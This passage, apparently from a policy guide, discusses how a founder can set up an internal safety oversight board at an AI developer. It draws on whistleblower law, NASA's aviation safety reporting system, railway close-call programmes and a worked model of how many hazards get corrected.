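If the company keeps quiet about a problem, an overseer may learn of it only from an employee willing to risk her job. EU rules on whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect current and former workers, contractors and some others who report a breach internally or to an authority. The AI Office runs a channel for such reports. The rules protect someone who goes public only in certain cases, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

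These rules cover breaches of law, so a worker who reports a danger that no law forbids has less protection. They also work through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but can't count on a European court to get her job back if she is fired for it.

California's law bars developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of the reports at least every quarter. The law therefore gives a finding a route to the board that does not depend on a manager's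 summary, although a quarter is a long time when models come out every 110 days.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors who test models and product engineers who happen to discover a problem, though California's general law protects employees who report illegal acts. It also doesn't cover reports to METR or other private evaluators. A covered employee could therefore be protected if she tells the attorney general that her team skipped a test, but not protected under this law if she tells an evaluator working on site.

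New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The state's general labour law already protects current and former employees who tell a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law covers more people than California's AI law, and the danger does not have to be catastrophic. But employees are usually expected to try to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

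These laws mostly help staff after they have been punished for speaking up, and a court may take years to decide whether they were. Anonymity also offers little protection when only four people saw the test result. The oversight body's founders can add a faster protection by requiring the developer to include a term in its employment and exit contracts allowing staff to speak to the body and its evaluators without telling the company first. Security rules can still limit what staff hand over, as long as the list of forbidden subjects is short and staff get it in advance.

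## Starting a new body where trust is low

If the founder's assessment shows that staff are afraid to report problems and managers dismiss warnings, the trust studies suggest her new body will struggle, but they don't cover what to do about it. She can build trust before the body opens, design the body to need less trust, or get a law that compels the developer to cooperate.

Building trust before starting a new body is slow. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release six during two years of trust-building, and managers who don't want oversight could keep asking for more time. None of the school or hospital studies tested whether raising trust beforehand makes a later body work, although that seems like the obvious lesson of the research. At one Chicago school, some of the trust came after the principal had used his new powers.

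The best-documented attempt to design around distrust comes from American aviation.

### The reporting programme that pilots avoided

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

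In spring 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme to collect reports of close calls. It promised not to punish most people who reported promptly, but pilots and controllers mostly did not report. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces part of their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People in aviation had supplied information for that study and believed the agency then manipulated the data or left it out.

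The FAA asked NASA to run its new Aviation Safety Reporting System rather than spend years trying to win people over itself. FAA's *NASA Reporting* explains that the agency saw that its power to punish would put people off reporting. NASA's researchers studied human error and could not discipline anyone. The FAA also negotiated with unions and trade associations, which agreed to recommend the programme after airlines' names and aircraft models were removed from the database. The system opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA paid for it, and an advisory committee drawn from across aviation oversaw it.

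Eisenbraun cites supporters' testimony that reports rose about tenfold. The FAA had already offered to waive punishment in 1975, so the waiver alone can't explain the rise. But NASA's arrival, the unions' support and the changes to the database came at about the same time, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Immunity probably mattered too. The FAA ran an earlier programme for near misses from 1968 to 1971, and when it withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell so far that it ended the programme.

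### How NASA protects people who report

NASA's form for reporting aviation safety problems has a separate strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident, because it must pass those on with the name attached. An analyst who knows the relevant branch of aviation reads the other reports and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy, and the analyst deletes anything in the text that could identify a person or company. NASA then can't reveal the reporter's name, even under pressure, because it no longer has it.

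FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections that are easy to confuse. The first stops the FAA from using a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish someone. The second applies when the FAA discovers a violation in some other way. It may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unqualified or incompetent;
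- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that she reported in time.

The second protection nearly wrecked the system in 1979. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, wanted to abolish that protection. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman answered that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. In the end, the FAA kept the waiver but narrowed it, so that a report protected only the person who sent it and no longer everyone involved in the incident.

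Reynard, who directed the system at NASA, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that this compromise probably saved it. He believed that such a system might survive without the waiver, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence. Critics had feared that a narrower waiver would discourage people from reporting, but *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) reports a volume of 32,000 reports a year, up from about 3,000 at the start.

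The founder of an AI body can copy much of this. The legal text names NASA as the recipient of reports, a detail that AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, considers important. Naming NASA reassured people more than a promise of "some third party" would have. A developer's charter should likewise name the outside group that will receive reports, so that management can't quietly replace it with a friendlier one.

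The FAA's waiver needs changing for AI because it limits what the FAA can do to a pilot, while an AI researcher mostly fears her employer. The developer therefore has to promise not to try to identify or punish people who submit reports.

If removing an employee's name from a tip isn't enough to protect them, the outside group could hide the tip among routine requests. For example, it could ask for the full records of ten test runs every week, usually all chosen at random. When an employee has mentioned a worrying run, the group would include that one and choose the other nine at random. As long as the run looks ordinary on the list, a manager can't tell whether anyone has talked.

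### What millions of reports can't prove

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. It now usually gets more than 10,000 reports a month. So many people would be unlikely to report their own mistakes to an organisation they distrusted, although some file mainly to secure the waiver.

The total number of reports does not measure the number of hazards, because several people may report the same event and, as *ASRS Database Online* says, NASA does not verify what they write. NASA also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), which covers a separate reporting programme, describes a drop from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June and lists the season, safer flying and less willingness to report as possible reasons.

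Accidents can still happen after people report a danger. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Pilots had reported about 18 close calls a year between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport through one reporting programme. Radar data showed that helicopters on two local routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane about 67 times a year. Pilots had no fixed distance for a "close call", so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of how many close calls went unreported.

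Before the midair collision over the Potomac River, the FAA had received enough warnings to justify action. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters and did not act on recommendations from local controllers. After a near collision in 2013, a local working group proposed moving helicopters away from the airport. The FAA never did so, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. A founder who sets up a protected reporting channel for a new AI oversight body also needs someone who will act on the reports.

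### Reform in small tested steps

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, who described how governments copy the form of institutions without the function, proposed a remedy in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation* (2013). The paper recommends that reformers start with a problem that people in the organisation recognise, instead of a model solution from elsewhere. Once they have permission to experiment, they should try small changes, check the results quickly and adjust. It also recommends involving many people besides the leaders, so that the change doesn't depend on one champion.

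A new safety board that followed this advice might start with a specific problem, such as three test results that reached directors after a launch last year, rather than copy OpenAI's charter. For a month, it could let testers send their results straight to the board's secretary. It would then count how many arrived in time, ask the testers what got in their way, and change the procedure. This suits an organisation with little trust because staff can judge the board by whether it did what it promised last month, without having to believe in a grand plan.

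Matt Andrews tested the step-by-step theory on thirty successful public reforms in *Explaining Positive Deviance in Public Sector Reforms in Development* (2015). Most of the evidence fitted this theory better than the idea of a strong leader with a ready solution, though that approach worked too. Because the study covered only successful reforms, it can't show how often small steps fail. Andrews had also helped to invent the method he was testing.

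American railways have tried something similar. Between 1998 and 2012, the railway regulator tested four ways of changing safety culture, according to the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre. One was a confidential system for reporting close calls, with trials at four railways. The Federal Railroad Administration says that teams of workers, managers and regulators looked for causes and chose fixes, and employees then heard what had changed. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* reports that at one site derailments fell by about 15% and all nine measures of safety culture improved. Results from one site are weak evidence, since the railway could have been improving for other reasons.

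For the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), researchers questioned safety managers and review-team members at another large railway to help the railway strengthen its trial.

Small steps work when mistakes do little harm and results come quickly. A failed experiment with a budget form wastes a few weeks, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once outsiders have copied it. The board should therefore experiment with procedures, such as who reads which results, but have fixed rules for severe hazards from its first day. One such rule could forbid the company from releasing a model or using it internally while a severe finding is unresolved.

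Disasters are also so rare that the board can learn almost nothing from them. It can learn from close calls instead, as the aviation industry does, because they are more common and the people involved can usually still explain what happened.

### Choosing among the three courses

Once a law exists, compelling disclosure is quicker than building trust, but Reynard warned that mandatory reporting may bring in more reports of lower quality. People answer only what the form asks. A regulator can compel a developer to hand over logs, test records and incident notices, but it can't make an engineer volunteer that she thought the test was too easy.

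| Course | When it fits | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust first | The danger is years away and managers want to change | Stop a risky release next month |
| Design for less trust | Staff would talk to a neutral outsider | Make managers act on what staff say |
| Compel | The facts are in records that an authority can check | Get candid opinions |

The founder of an oversight body at a frontier developer, where the danger may be close, should start with the body's design. She should then give it the power to compel people wherever it needs records or obedience, and add spot checks like those in Gujarat. Trust may grow as staff watch what happens to the first people who report, but the body will still have its records and powers if it doesn't.

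### A worked case

Suppose an AI developer is setting up an internal safety board. It recently dismissed two researchers whom colleagues regarded as critics, and staff are frightened. The board can ask for a delay, but the chief executive decides whether to grant it.

Before the board opens, auditors search last year's messages and test records. They find 20 hazards that someone had noticed, of which staff had reported 6, so the founder sets reporting at 0.3. From interviews and past cases she guesses 0.8 for noticing, 0.7 for understanding, 0.8 for ruling correctly and 0.7 for obeying. The chain gives

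0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.09

so the company corrects about one hazard in eleven. Reporting is the weakest step.

She has enough influence to win one change this year. An outside group could run a protected channel, which she hopes would raise reporting to 0.6, or the company could make the board's delays binding, which she thinks would raise obedience to 0.95. The table shows the share of hazards corrected under each remedy, first with her values and then with one value changed.

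| Assumption | No change | Protected channel | Binding delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own values | 9% | 19% | 13% |
| Staff already report 0.5 of noticed hazards | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| The company obeys only 0.3 of rulings | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| The channel raises reporting only to 0.4 | 9% | 13% | 13% |

Under her own estimates, the channel is clearly better. But binding delays would be better if staff already report more than about 44% of the hazards they notice, or if the company obeys fewer than roughly half of the board's rulings. Her audit found 6 reports out of 20, so the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, a range that includes values above the 44% threshold. Her figure for obedience is even less certain, because nobody has yet asked this company to do anything expensive.

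If the value for noticing were 0.4 instead of 0.8, every figure in the table would halve and her choice would stay the same, so she shouldn't spend money on measuring it more precisely before she chooses.

She should still start with the channel, because she can open it in weeks and replace it if it fails, whereas a fight over the charter might take all year. But she should find out early whether the company obeys. If it doesn't, she should switch to the fight over powers, because staff won't keep using a channel that the company ignores.

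### The first two years

The reporting channel should open within three months. The company should sign a promise not to try to identify reporters and not to punish anyone for an honest mistake they report within ten days. The promise should list what it excludes, such as theft and sabotage, so that people know in advance what isn't protected. Each reporter needs an answer within days, because people who hear nothing stop reporting. NASA used to return the identification strip from each report with a letter of thanks, its latest newsletter and, where possible, a personal note from the analyst.

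The first contested decision should come between the sixth month and the twelfth, unless a serious hazard forces it earlier. A good first case has strong evidence and puts a noticeable but manageable burden on the company, such as a two-week delay to repeat a test. The evidence should come from routine records if possible, because if it comes from a tip, managers will wonder who gave it. The board shouldn't invent a dispute, but if it has agreed with management about everything for a year, the founder should ask whether the board is seeing the hard cases.

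Within a month of that decision, the board publishes what it asked for, how the company responded, including any refusal, and what changed. It leaves out anything that would help an attacker. Staff should also get a regular summary of the problems people reported and what the company did about them, without details that would identify a team.

Between months 18 and 24, an outside reviewer chosen by neither the board nor management repeats the anonymous survey and the search of records. The reviewer needs larger samples than the founder had. A rise from 6 reported hazards in 20 to 11 in 20 could easily be chance, but a rise from 24 in 80 to 44 in 80 would be very unlikely to be.

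### When to rebuild

Because a running institution is hard to change, as Stix warned, the charter should state in advance which events would lead to rebuilding the body:

- the company identifies someone who used the protected channel and punishes her;
- the board first hears of a severe hazard from a journalist or regulator, although staff had known for weeks;
- the company refuses two well-supported rulings without a reason that the outside reviewer accepts;
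- after two years, staff report no larger share of the hazards they notice than they did at the start.

A drop in the number of reports is not enough, and neither is one lost argument.

The founder of a new body should change what people distrust and keep the rest. In 1976 the FAA kept the purpose of its safety reporting programme and the offer of immunity, but moved the reports to NASA. If an AI developer's staff fear exposure, the founder should likewise replace the group that receives their reports. If the problem is that the company ignores rulings, replacing that group won't help, and the founder needs a regulator or a legally binding agreement to enforce them. If the developer refuses both, the board's members should resign and explain why in public, because staying on without influence would let everyone else believe that someone is checking the company.
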